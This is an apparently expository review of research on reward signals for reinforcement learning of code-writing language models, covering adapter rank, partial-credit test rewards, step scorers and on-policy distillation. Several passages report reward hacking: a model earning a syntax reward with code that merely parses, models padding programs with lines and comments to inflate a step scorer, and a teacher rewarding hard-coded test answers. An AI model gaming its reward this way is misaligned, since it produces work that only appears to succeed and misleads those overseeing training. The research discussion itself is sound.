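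Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student project at Stanford, tested whether denser rewards require higher-rank adapters, using mathematics problems and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The three rewards scored the final answer, each step of the reasoning, or every token. A rank-1 adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning with all three: 55.0% against 55.3% for answers, 46.7% against 48.3% for steps (at the peak, before training with that reward collapsed), and 42.7% against 42.0% for tokens. Gernitis concludes that the course of optimization, not the amount of information, determines how large an adapter has to be.

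The experiment does not support a claim that strong. Each run had 100 updates of 16 attempts, with at most 1,536 tokens per attempt, so the densest reward covered fewer than 2.5 million tokens. Even that may not have filled the capacity of a rank-1 adapter. But success at rank 1 is still weak evidence for the bit count, because rank 1 worked just as well with a reward that should have supplied hundreds of times more bits.

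*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that high-rank LoRA adapters trained with GRPO on hard mathematics problems used only a small fraction of their rank, while adapters with a different structure spread their changes over many more directions. So an RL run may leave most of an adapter unused because of how the adapter is built, however many bits the reward contains.

### Why so few results can change a model so much

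Gernitis's experiment also shows how quickly RL can work. With the reward for final answers, 1,600 attempts raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 52%. Those attempts supplied at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, so judging only by bits per token, one would expect almost no effect.

One explanation is that the few bits in the reward concern whether the program works, whereas most of the bits in supervised targets concern wording, names and layout, which are noise if the only goal is a working program. RL would then have a higher signal-to-noise ratio, even though its signal is much weaker.

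The group of eight attempts at the median function shows how this can happen. Two attempts pass, with an advantage of +1.73 each, and six fail, with −0.58 each. Suppose half of the programs use the name `s` for the sorted list and the other half use `ordered`, with each name appearing in one passing program and three failing ones. The pushes on `s` add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If only the passing programs handle even-length lists, that branch gets a push of 2 × 1.73 = +3.46. In practice the names won't divide so evenly within one group, but over many groups the accidental differences tend to cancel while the push toward the even-length branch keeps adding up. Morris and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why RL could work with only 13 parameters. SFT on the reference program would push up both its variable name and its even-length branch.

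The explanation is plausible but easy to overstate. Even if all the information in a test result concerns success, the update it causes is mostly noise, because GRPO penalizes a failed program's correct tokens along with its wrong ones. SFT also averages over examples. If a thousand reference programs all follow different naming habits, the model won't settle on any one of them, though it still uses capacity to learn which names are common.

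Part of the evidence for this argument is that, in practice, fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts tends to work less well than RL, even though it computes a loss on every token. If dense targets were valuable in themselves, it should work better. But this kind of fine-tuning gets outside information only from the test results, and it discards the failures, so RL's advantage may come partly from using more of the results.

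A high signal-to-noise ratio also can't make up for too few bits. RL could not teach a model English from pass/fail results, because too much would have to change. It works when the model is already close to the desired behavior, as Gernitis's model was. RL mainly made that model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. Before training, a single sampled answer was correct 30% of the time, but at least one of four samples was correct on 53.5% of problems. After training, the model's most likely answer was correct on about 52%, though under somewhat different test conditions.

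Zhao makes a similar point in defending the claim that code suits supervised learning better. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series are apparent counterexamples, since they improved at programming through RL. Zhao replies that RL worked in every successful system of this kind because the model had already learned the structure of code from supervised pretraining, and that RL then relied on compilers and tests to check the model's programs.

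The experiments with small adapters support that part of the reply. Thirteen parameters are too few to store the knowledge needed to solve word problems, but they can redirect a model that already has it. There is less support for Zhao's further point that these systems succeed by restoring the detailed feedback that a single reward discards, because BoostLoRA and, to a lesser extent, the contest model of Ficek and colleagues improved at Python with only a 0/1 reward.

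From the same starting point, SFT raised that contest model's score by 25.0 points, and RL alone raised it by 3.2. RL after SFT added another 1.8 points from 39,936 rollouts, whereas 1,600 rollouts raised accuracy by about 14 points in Gernitis's experiment. This difference in RL gains makes sense if RL depends on what a model can already do. RL has plenty to reinforce when a model often produces a correct answer among four samples, but very little when it seldom earns full credit on olympiad problems. SFT could teach the missing skills using the stronger model's solutions.

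### A theorem about outcomes and steps

Theory offers some support for learning from outcomes alone, under a condition that programs written token by token don't easily meet. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from a score for each step of an H-step task with learning from only the total score. They prove that learning from totals increases the data needed by a factor that grows at most as a power of H, rather than exponentially as researchers had feared.

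The proof turns the second kind of data into the first. Given many recorded attempts with their totals, the method looks for a rule that assigns scores to steps so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible. It then uses this rule to estimate how well some new policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, would do. With N recorded attempts and K candidate rules, one of them correct, the error of the estimate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most about

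H^(3/2) · √(C · log(K/δ) / N)

For a given accuracy, the number of attempts therefore has to grow in proportion to H³ × C.

C measures coverage, which is how well the recorded attempts represent what the new policy would do. For each situation and action, we divide the probability that the new policy reaches that situation and takes that action by the probability of the same pair in the recorded attempts. C is the largest of these ratios. A pair that is twice as likely under the new policy as in the records has a ratio of 2. If the new policy produces a pair that never appears in the records, C is infinite and the guarantee is useless.

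Suppose a path has 40 junctions where a walker can turn left or right, and both turns lead to the same next junction. The recorded walkers turned at random, and the best policy is to turn left every time. Half of the recorded walkers turned left at any given junction, so C is 2. The complete best route, however, appears only once in 2⁴⁰ walks on average, or about one in 1.1 trillion. A method that had to find whole routes in the records would therefore need about that many walks, whereas the theorem's requirement is proportional to 40³ × 2 = 128,000. Far fewer walks are enough because different routes pass through the same junctions. The turns before a junction vary independently of the turns after it, so the totals have to be consistent with every combination of the two, which determines how much each part contributes.

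A language model's situation at each step is the entire text so far, so texts that begin differently never reach the same situation. The last situation contains the whole program. Covering every step therefore means covering every complete program, and C can become as large as the number the theorem was meant to avoid. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their results to a related method that trains language models on preferences between texts.

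So the theorem doesn't show that a pass/fail result is nearly as good as step scores for a model that writes code one token at a time. It might apply approximately if the model treated different beginnings of a program as equivalent, such as two that both sort the list but give it different names. Pretrained models probably do this to some extent, which would help explain why outcome rewards work as well as they do, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

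The theorem also does not settle the comparison with SFT. Step scores and outcome scores both measure only what the model has tried. If none of its attempts handles even-length lists, neither kind of score contains the missing branch, whereas a reference program does.

### Learning about steps from verdicts alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, show that a model can learn to find faulty steps without receiving any feedback about steps. They trained models to judge solutions to mathematics problems. The judge reasons about a solution in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then decides whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward depends only on that final verdict.

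The step marks still improved. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. This was higher than the 78.3 scored by a 72-billion-parameter judge whose training had included labels for individual steps. The smaller model was trained on only 3,200 solutions, each labeled correct or incorrect. The rewards used no other outside information, so the model received at most 3,200 bits of new information, however many verdicts it produced.

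The researchers explain this with an inequality. The information that the judge's written reasoning contains about the steps is at least

H(D | R) − H(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The first term is how uncertain the correct verdict D is after the judge has read the solution but before it has reasoned (R). The second is the entropy of the judge's error rate Pₑ, and the third is how uncertain the verdict would remain for someone who knew which steps were valid (Y). If both verdicts are equally likely before the judge reasons, its final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and knowing which steps are valid settles the verdict completely, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits of information about which steps are valid.

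The guarantee is at most one bit per solution. Finding the first wrong step among ten takes up to 3.3 bits, so most of the judge's skill must come from mathematical ability it already had. The experimental results are consistent with this. When Fan and colleagues had a model give its marks without reasoning first, the step score rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at verdicts while its step marks first improved and then got worse, apparently because it was using a shortcut to reach the verdict.

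The gains were also smaller on tasks where a model uses tools over many turns. Average accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on these tasks, depending on the model. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to a looser connection between steps and outcomes, since an attempt can fail because of something the model never did, with no single step clearly at fault. They didn't test code, but programs often fail this way too. The faulty median function, for example, fails only because the even-length case is missing.

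## Rewards for partly correct programs and for intermediate steps

The faulty median function passes two of its three tests, but a 0/1 reward gives it the same 0 as a program that passes none. The simplest fix is to reward the fraction of tests passed, which gives the function 2/3. GRPO needs no other change, because it only compares rewards within a group.

### Partial credit for tests

Each test result carries at most one bit, so K tests carry at most K bits. The fraction of tests passed carries less because it doesn't show which ones passed. It has K + 1 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(K + 1) bits, which is 2 bits for three tests and about 6.7 bits for a hundred.

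Tests that pass and fail together lower the figure further. Suppose that in the group of eight median programs, two are correct, three sort the list but mishandle even lengths, and three don't sort at all and return whatever element is in the middle. The programs that don't sort still pass `median([5]) == 5`, so they score 1/3. Every program passes that test, so its result provides no information. On average the fraction carries 1.56 bits here, compared with 0.81 for the 0/1 reward. The advantages change as follows:

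| Program | Number in group | Advantage, 0/1 reward | Fraction passed | Advantage, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.44 |
| Sorts, wrong on even lengths | 3 | −0.58 | 2/3 | +0.16 |
| Doesn't sort | 3 | −0.58 | 1/3 | −1.12 |

The total push toward the sorting step nearly doubles, from 1.73 to 3.36. But the faulty function's advantage changes from negative to slightly positive, so training now makes its incorrect last line more likely. If none of the eight programs were correct, the 0/1 reward would produce no update. The fractional reward would score the faulty function highest in the group and reinforce it strongly.

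Rewarding a program for the fraction of tests it passes helps only if programs that pass more tests are generally closer to being correct. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming-contest problems in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They first confirmed that the fraction is a denser signal than a pass/fail result. In groups where scores differed, 47.2% of programs passed some tests but not all, and 77.5% of these groups contained at least three different scores.

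They then trained three models with each reward for 768 steps, sampling 16 programs for each of 64 problems per step. Besides GRPO, they used RLOO, a similar method that compares each program's reward with the average reward of the other programs sampled for the same problem and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Pass@1 below is the percentage of single attempts that pass every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

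| Model and method | Pass@1, 0/1 | Pass@1, fraction | Pass@16, 0/1 | Pass@16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

There were 403 test problems, so the 0.3-point gain in the first row is about one problem. The model learned faster with the fractional reward early in that run, but the lead disappeared. By the end, the model solved almost the same training problems with either reward, with agreement on 97% of them. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching from the fractional reward to the 0/1 reward after 256 steps.

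To find out why, the researchers took 392 problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. For each problem, they got a correct program from a stronger model, made a single tiny GRPO update on the failed programs, and measured whether the correct program had become more probable. Its probability barely rose, because some of the failed programs raised it and others lowered it, and these effects mostly cancelled.

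One of the problems is to replace each cell of a grid with the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided by each cell passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it time out. Another program took a more promising approach but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so the unproductive approach got the higher reward. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to sort the failed programs into those that were nearly correct and those with an unproductive approach. On 36.5% of the 318 problems that had both kinds, the best unproductive program passed more tests than the best nearly correct one. These figures depend on which programs DeepSeek-R1 classed as nearly correct, and the update could also have made some other correct program more likely, but the figures are consistent with the training results.

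### Correcting for the number of easy tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, blame the mix of easy and hard tests. On TACO, a collection of contest problems, they counted a test as easy if more than 80% of an untrained model's programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. A model can therefore raise the fraction of tests it passes by passing a few more easy ones, without passing any more of the hard ones.

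Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight of roughly

w = e^(−2ρ) / N(ρ)

where ρ is the share of sampled programs that pass the test and N(ρ) is a smoothed count of the tests with a similar ρ. The numerator favors hard tests. The denominator stops a large number of easy tests from outweighing a few hard ones.

Their example has 100 easy tests (ρ = 0.95) and 10 hard ones (ρ = 0.20). Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

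| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if every test passes | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction of tests | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Weighting tests by difficulty isn't enough on its own, because easy tests outnumber hard ones ten to one and still dominate the sum. B scores higher after also correcting for the number of tests of each kind.

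B may not deserve to, because it fails half the easy tests and a program can pass a hard test for a bad reason. For example, with the pass rates in the group of eight median programs, VeRPO's weights for the three tests would be about 0.26, 0.13 and 0.58. The faulty function would score 0.39, and a function that returned 2.5 for every list would score 0.58. VeRPO partly guards against this by adding a separate reward for passing the whole suite.

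Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems and compared VeRPO with GRPO using a 0/1 reward. With one attempt per problem, VeRPO's average over six benchmarks was 1.26 points higher. When the model had up to four attempts and saw the results of running each one, the difference grew to 3.12 points, and the score on problems from the contest site Codeforces rose from 31.6% to 40.4%. The share of groups with no signal fell from 60–70% to below 25% for most of training. Because training runs the tests anyway, the calculation took only 0.10 seconds per iteration, less than 0.02% of the training time.

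Not all of the Codeforces gain comes from partial credit, as the versions with parts removed make clear:

| Reward, up to four attempts | Codeforces |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 0/1 | 31.6% |
| Fraction only | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's whole-suite reward only | 34.7% |
| Whole-suite reward plus fraction | 35.8% |
| Whole-suite reward plus weighted tests | 40.4% |

About three of the nearly nine points came without any partial credit, possibly from VeRPO's preference for solving a problem in fewer attempts. The plain fraction added one more point, and the weights added almost five.

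In both studies, rewarding the fraction of tests passed was, on its own, no better than a 0/1 reward. The two groups of researchers differ on whether reweighting the tests helps. Li and colleagues weighted tests by difficulty without correcting for the number of tests, an approach that also gave Wang and colleagues mixed results. Li and colleagues also allowed only one attempt per problem, and VeRPO's advantage was small in that setting. Partial credit can probably help, but the gain depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as how the tests are weighted.

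### Rewards that need no passing tests

A program can also earn credit before it passes any test. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something, then adds up to 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. A version of the faulty median program that prints its answers would score 0.87. A program that printed "hello" for every input would score 0.6, and in a group where most programs crash, GRPO would reinforce it.

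*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards separately. The format reward checks that the answer has the required layout, and the syntax reward checks that the code parses. The static checking reward comes from analyzing the code for errors without running it. The similarity reward measures how closely the code resembles a reference program, but as with SFT, resemblance doesn't guarantee that the code works. The execution reward comes from running tests.

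They used GRPO on the hard part of a large programming dataset and trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write from left to right, as most language models do. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over several passes. These are the results on HumanEval:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
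|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 88.4% | 84.8% | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| Format | 88.4% | 84.1% | 62.2% | 64.0% |
| Syntax | 89.6% | 84.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Similarity | 86.6% | 84.1% | 68.9% | 64.0% |
| Static checking | 85.4% | 85.4% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Execution | 91.5% | 84.8% | 59.1% | 68.3% |

The syntax reward cut DiffuCoder's score from 0.652 to 0.494, which means it solved 26 fewer of the 164 problems. It also lowered the model's scores on the other four benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. For example, a median function that contains only `return 0` is wrong but still parses, so it would earn the syntax reward. The left-to-right models changed little under the same reward, perhaps because nearly all their programs already parsed, which left GRPO with almost no differences in reward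 to learn from.

The researchers recommend static checking, which by their count did better than execution on three of the four models and cut training time by up to half for some models. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because one HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so the two rewards differ by one problem on Seed-Coder. Execution also did better for Dream-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Static checking can't find the fault in the median function either, because the function is valid code. But the comparison shows that running tests isn't always the better reward when few programs pass them.

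When the format and execution rewards were added together, DiffuCoder's HumanEval score fell to 47.6%, lower than with either reward alone. Introducing the rewards in stages, and moving on only once the model did well enough on the current one, brought the score back to 64.6% at best, roughly its starting level. Masud and colleagues advise developers to use similarity or step scores only to supplement test results. They describe one method that rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program works.

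### Assigning blame to particular tokens

Some checkers report where they found a problem, and the reward can use that location. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that does this. A grammar checker flags invalid tokens as the model writes them. When the program is complete, a linter scans it for common mistakes and security problems, and for robotics tasks a simulator runs it. The method traces each finding back to the tokens responsible and adjusts their reward.

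Test results don't show which part of the code caused them, so the method spreads their reward or penalty evenly over all of it. The faulty median function has no errors that a grammar checker or linter could detect, so the method doesn't solve the credit assignment problem there. Finding the responsible line requires something that can interpret the failure, such as a teacher model that scores each token or the model itself with the error message in its context.

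The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model with PPO. Its score rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, and it rose from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has more tests per problem. On 80 robotics tasks, programs that failed with a Python error fell from 77 to 11, and the number of tasks solved rose from 0 to 14.

These gains are large, but they are measured against the model before training, not against the same training with one reward at the end. On MBPP, the reward also included test results and a measure of how closely the program's data flow matched a reference. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues say they still need to test how much the token-level part contributes. The robotics results suggest that this part may help most with errors a checker can locate. Most of the programs that no longer failed with a Python error still didn't solve the task.

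### Training a model to score steps

A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of an attempt. For code, the steps are usually lines. Labels for training it are hard to get, because nobody has marked which lines of a model's programs are wrong, and paying people to do it would be expensive.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, got their labels from the tests. They cut a program off after some line and had the model write the rest 20 times. If any of the 20 programs passed every test, they counted the lines up to the cut as correct. They then used binary search to find where the program went wrong.

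With the three-line faulty median function, the search starts after line 2, `s = sorted(xs)`. A correct ending is still possible there, and at least one of the 20 completions will probably pass, so lines 1 and 2 count as correct. The search then moves to the point after line 3, `return s[len(s)//2]`. The function has already returned its answer by then, so every completion fails unless the model defines `median` again. This locates the faulty line, which no single test result could do, but it requires test results from up to 40 more programs.

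The labels are also unreliable on hard problems. If the model correctly finishes a good beginning only one time in ten, there is a 12% chance that all 20 completions fail and the good lines are labeled "incorrect". If it succeeds only one time in a hundred, that chance rises to 82%.

Dai and colleagues trained a scorer to predict these labels and used it in two ways during PPO. They added its score to the reward at the end of each line, with a weight of 0.25 for programs that failed the tests and 0.025 for programs that passed. They also used the scorer as the starting point for the second network that PPO trains, called the value network. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

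| Use of the scorer | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 62.4% | 27.5% |
| Line rewards | 76.0% | 63.4% | 28.5% |
| Value network | 75.4% | 63.1% | 29.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 65.4% | 30.1% |

The gains are modest but appear on all three benchmarks, and a second model from ByteDance improved too. On LiveCodeBench, most of Qwen's gain came from the better value network, which doesn't change what the model is rewarded for. The scorer helped consistently only with responses longer than 100 tokens. With shorter responses, it made no difference or slightly hurt performance.

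The model also learned to exploit the scorer. Every line with a positive score added to the total, so the model could get a higher total by writing more lines. To prevent this, the researchers divided each score by the number of lines. The model could then still raise its score by filling the program with comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so the researchers had to give comments a score of zero.

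These 2024 results come from models that are weak by current standards, and they didn't settle how to label steps. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) avoids sampling completions. According to Masud and colleagues, its method changes and restructures existing code and uses a compiler to verify the results.

### DeepSeek's objections to learned scorers

DeepSeek decided against process rewards. For mathematics, code and logic, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewards based on fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for steps or complete answers in these tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit learned rewards in large-scale RL. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computation.

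They had tried scoring individual steps early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists three reasons they gave up: steps in general reasoning were hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step was hard to judge, and a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

The published evidence is too weak to support "inevitably." *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph in which the reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces falls, but the scorer in that experiment rated the helpfulness of complete responses. The graph is therefore evidence about learned rewards in general, not about scorers of intermediate steps in particular. The same is true of one of Wang and colleagues' runs, in which training with a 7-billion-parameter scorer of whole programs collapsed after about 190 steps. Dai and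 colleagues' scorer was also exploitable, but with two corrections it still improved the model.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, provide more direct evidence from mathematics. When they trained on the step scores combined into one reward for the whole solution, the reward rose but the number of correct answers stayed flat. Their method uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the step scorer only when every answer is wrong. Each step then gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps, compared with the group average. They report that this raised average accuracy by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

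If some habit raises every score in the group by the same amount, subtracting the group's average cancels the increase, so the model gains nothing from the habit. A habit that only some of the answers have would still be rewarded. The method also relies on the scorer for the hardest problems, where its scores agreed least with the correct answers. Those scores may still be better than no signal. For the smaller model, 45.6% of problems in the MATH dataset gave groups with no right answer before training, and one pass of ordinary GRPO lowered this only to 39.9%.

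### Whether dense rewards repay their cost

Most of these comparisons train each model for the same number of updates, so they don't account for the computation a dense reward uses. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares methods given the same number of generated tokens, and also at equal training time. Its 1,668 training runs, on six models with up to 4 billion parameters, all used math problems with numerical answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about code.

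The researchers preregistered each study by recording their hypotheses and main comparisons before running it, though in internal files rather than a public registry. They also set an equivalence margin in advance, and counted two methods as equivalent only if a statistical test could rule out a difference larger than that margin. The margin was 2 percentage points in most studies, 1 point in four of them, and 3 points in a study that compared methods after equal numbers of updates. Without a margin, the lack of a significant difference in a small, noisy study could be mistaken for evidence that there was no difference.

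Their main dense reward works much like Dai and colleagues' labels. It cuts each solution at five places and samples four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment's credit is the change in this estimate from its start to its end. If one of four continuations succeeds before a segment and three of four succeed after it, the segment gets +0.5.

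The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. This agrees with a simple estimate. With evenly spaced cuts, each continuation is half a solution long on average, so 20 of them add up to about ten extra solutions for every one the model trains on. Within a limit of 12.25 million tokens, GRPO with a 0/1 reward made 584 updates, while the dense reward allowed 50.

After equal numbers of updates, the dense reward was 1.5 points ahead on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal tokens it was 14.3 points behind. It did less badly at equal training time, because generating continuations in large batches is faster than training on the same number of tokens, but it was still 7.8 points behind. Using fewer continuations reduced the loss. On twelve new random seeds, the differences from ordinary GRPO were:

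| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

These runs stopped early, when the dense reward had used up its tokens, which might favor ordinary GRPO. In another study, Singh and colleagues therefore let four dense-reward methods train for as long as ordinary GRPO took to use the whole budget, and allowed longer solutions. None scored higher than ordinary GRPO. The version with four continuations was 3.3 points behind, and one that also trained on its continuations was 5.2 behind. The two closest were both 1.1 points behind. One was equivalent to ordinary GRPO within 2 points, but the result for the other, which used a single continuation per cut, was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

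Predicting how promising a partial solution is takes less compute than sampling continuations from it. The researchers tried this with a simple regression on the model's internal activations. At equal tokens, one version scored 0.7 points above ordinary GRPO and the other 0.4 below, both equivalent to it within the 2-point margin. Fitting the regression lengthened training by almost a quarter, so at equal training time the two versions scored 0.7 and 1.2 points below GRPO. This method is closer to a trained process reward model, which also replaces sampling with prediction once it has its labels.

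For code, each continuation would also have to be run against the tests, which would take even more computation. Step scores might be more useful for longer programs, as Dai and colleagues found above 100 tokens. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points when solutions were limited to 768 tokens, less than half the deficit with a limit of 380. Partial credit for passing some tests avoids most of this computation because it uses test results that are already available.

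Singh and colleagues also tried using the computation to choose problems. Before each update, their method predicted the model's chance of success on 24 candidate problems and trained mainly on those where it was closest to one half. With the same number of tokens, the gain was 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the other four models didn't improve significantly with the same pool of problems. Even these gains were small in practical terms, since ordinary GRPO came within half a point of them when the researchers doubled its initial learning rate.

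## Scoring every token of the model's own programs

In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, sampling continuations to score each part of an attempt did not help enough to justify the compute it took. A stronger model can score every token of an attempt with much less compute, because it only has to read the attempt once. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student.

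A student model usually learns from a teacher by imitating the teacher's programs, as the contest model of Ficek and colleagues did during SFT. This gives the student a target for every token, but only in text the teacher wrote.

### Compounding errors in imitation

A student might start the median function with `m = len(xs)//2`, before sorting. The program could still be correct if the next line sorted the list. But if every program in the training data sorts first, the data has no examples of how to continue from this opening, and the student may go on to `return xs[m]`, which is wrong even for `[3,1,2]`. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes this as compounding error. An early mistake that the teacher never makes leads the student into unfamiliar text, where it is more likely to make another.

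The problem is worst in long programs. Suppose the student has a 1% chance of going off course at each token and never recovers. In a 40-token program, about 7 tokens are off course on average. In a 400-token program, about 303 are, or 42 times as many for ten times the length. If the student recovered immediately after every slip, the averages would be 0.4 and 4. Real models fall between these two cases.

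Text sampled from a model can stop matching that model during training. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on samples of its own answers, its score on an instruction-following test fell. The samples matched the model exactly at first, but each batch differed slightly from the model's average behavior, so training on it changed the model a little. After the first such change, the model was being trained to reproduce the outputs of an earlier version of itself.

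DAgger, an imitation method from 2010, avoids the problem by letting the learner act and asking the teacher what to do in each situation the learner reaches. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

### How on-policy distillation works

1. The student writes a program, and the training software records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the program once, which yields the probability it would have given to each of those tokens after the same preceding text.
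3. Each token gets the advantage Aₜ = log p(teacher) − log p(student).
4. The update is the same as in RL, except that every token has its own advantage.

In the faulty median program, the important token is the `return` that opens the third line, because it ends the function before it can deal with even-length lists. If the student gave it a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05, its advantage is ln(0.05/0.6) = −2.48. Here it is beside three other tokens, also with assumed probabilities:

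| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `s`, the name of the sorted list | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| `sorted` | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| `return` | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| `s`, after `return` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

GRPO gave all four tokens the same score, −0.58. Most of the teacher's penalty fell on `return`, and none fell on the `s` after it, because a value from the list is natural to return. Thinking Machines found the same pattern in a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan that the student treated as arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to tokens that began misleading phrases. It gave the wrong final answer no penalty because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

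The penalty for calling the list `s` is less useful. The name is harmless, but the student is penalized because it nearly always picks the same name, while the teacher divides its probability among several. Part of the training signal in on-policy distillation therefore still goes to style, as in SFT. In a toy experiment, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that this kind of score also becomes unstable when the teacher is uncertain.

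Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the advantage is the negative of a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(student) · log [p(student) / p(teacher)]

The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If `return` and `m` were the student's only options at this position, and it gave `m` a probability of 0.4 while the teacher gave it 0.95, the divergence would be 0.6 × 2.48 − 0.4 × 0.87 = 1.14. Training lowers it by making `return` less likely and `m` more likely.

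The teacher's probabilities give the student new information at every token, unlike the loss on the student's own filtered programs. The method doesn't need tests and can score unfinished programs, but it does need a good teacher.

### How much computation it saves

Thinking Machines quotes a comparison by the Qwen team, which trained the same fine-tuned model with RL and, separately, with on-policy distillation. RL raised its score on AIME'24, a mathematics contest, from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. Distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the model scored 61.3% after RL and 63.3% after distillation.

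Thinking Machines then tried to reproduce the result with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. SFT on 400,000 prompts with worked answers had brought it to 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation took it to 70% in about 150 steps, using around 77,000 prompts. The researchers estimate that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation, depending on whether generating the teacher's solutions is counted. That estimate assumes that SFT would have kept improving along its earlier trend.

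Neither comparison isolates the effect of signal density, because the teachers also had knowledge that the students lacked. Another experiment comes closer by training the original Qwen3-8B base model with RL on mathematics problems, then using the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70. It also needed only shorter rollouts and smaller batches, which brought the total reduction in computation to a factor of 50 to 100.

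The copy had an easier job, though, because it only had to adopt methods that RL had already discovered. In Thinking Machines' interpretation, RL spends most of its computation searching for such methods and little on updating the model. In a further run, the student almost matched the teacher after training on 5,120 attempts at one problem, which fits that view. All these runs used mathematics, so they don't show that the savings would be as large for code.

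### Whether a student can game its teacher

Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behavior that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". But a teacher that had learned to hard-code test answers would reward the student, token by token, for doing the same.

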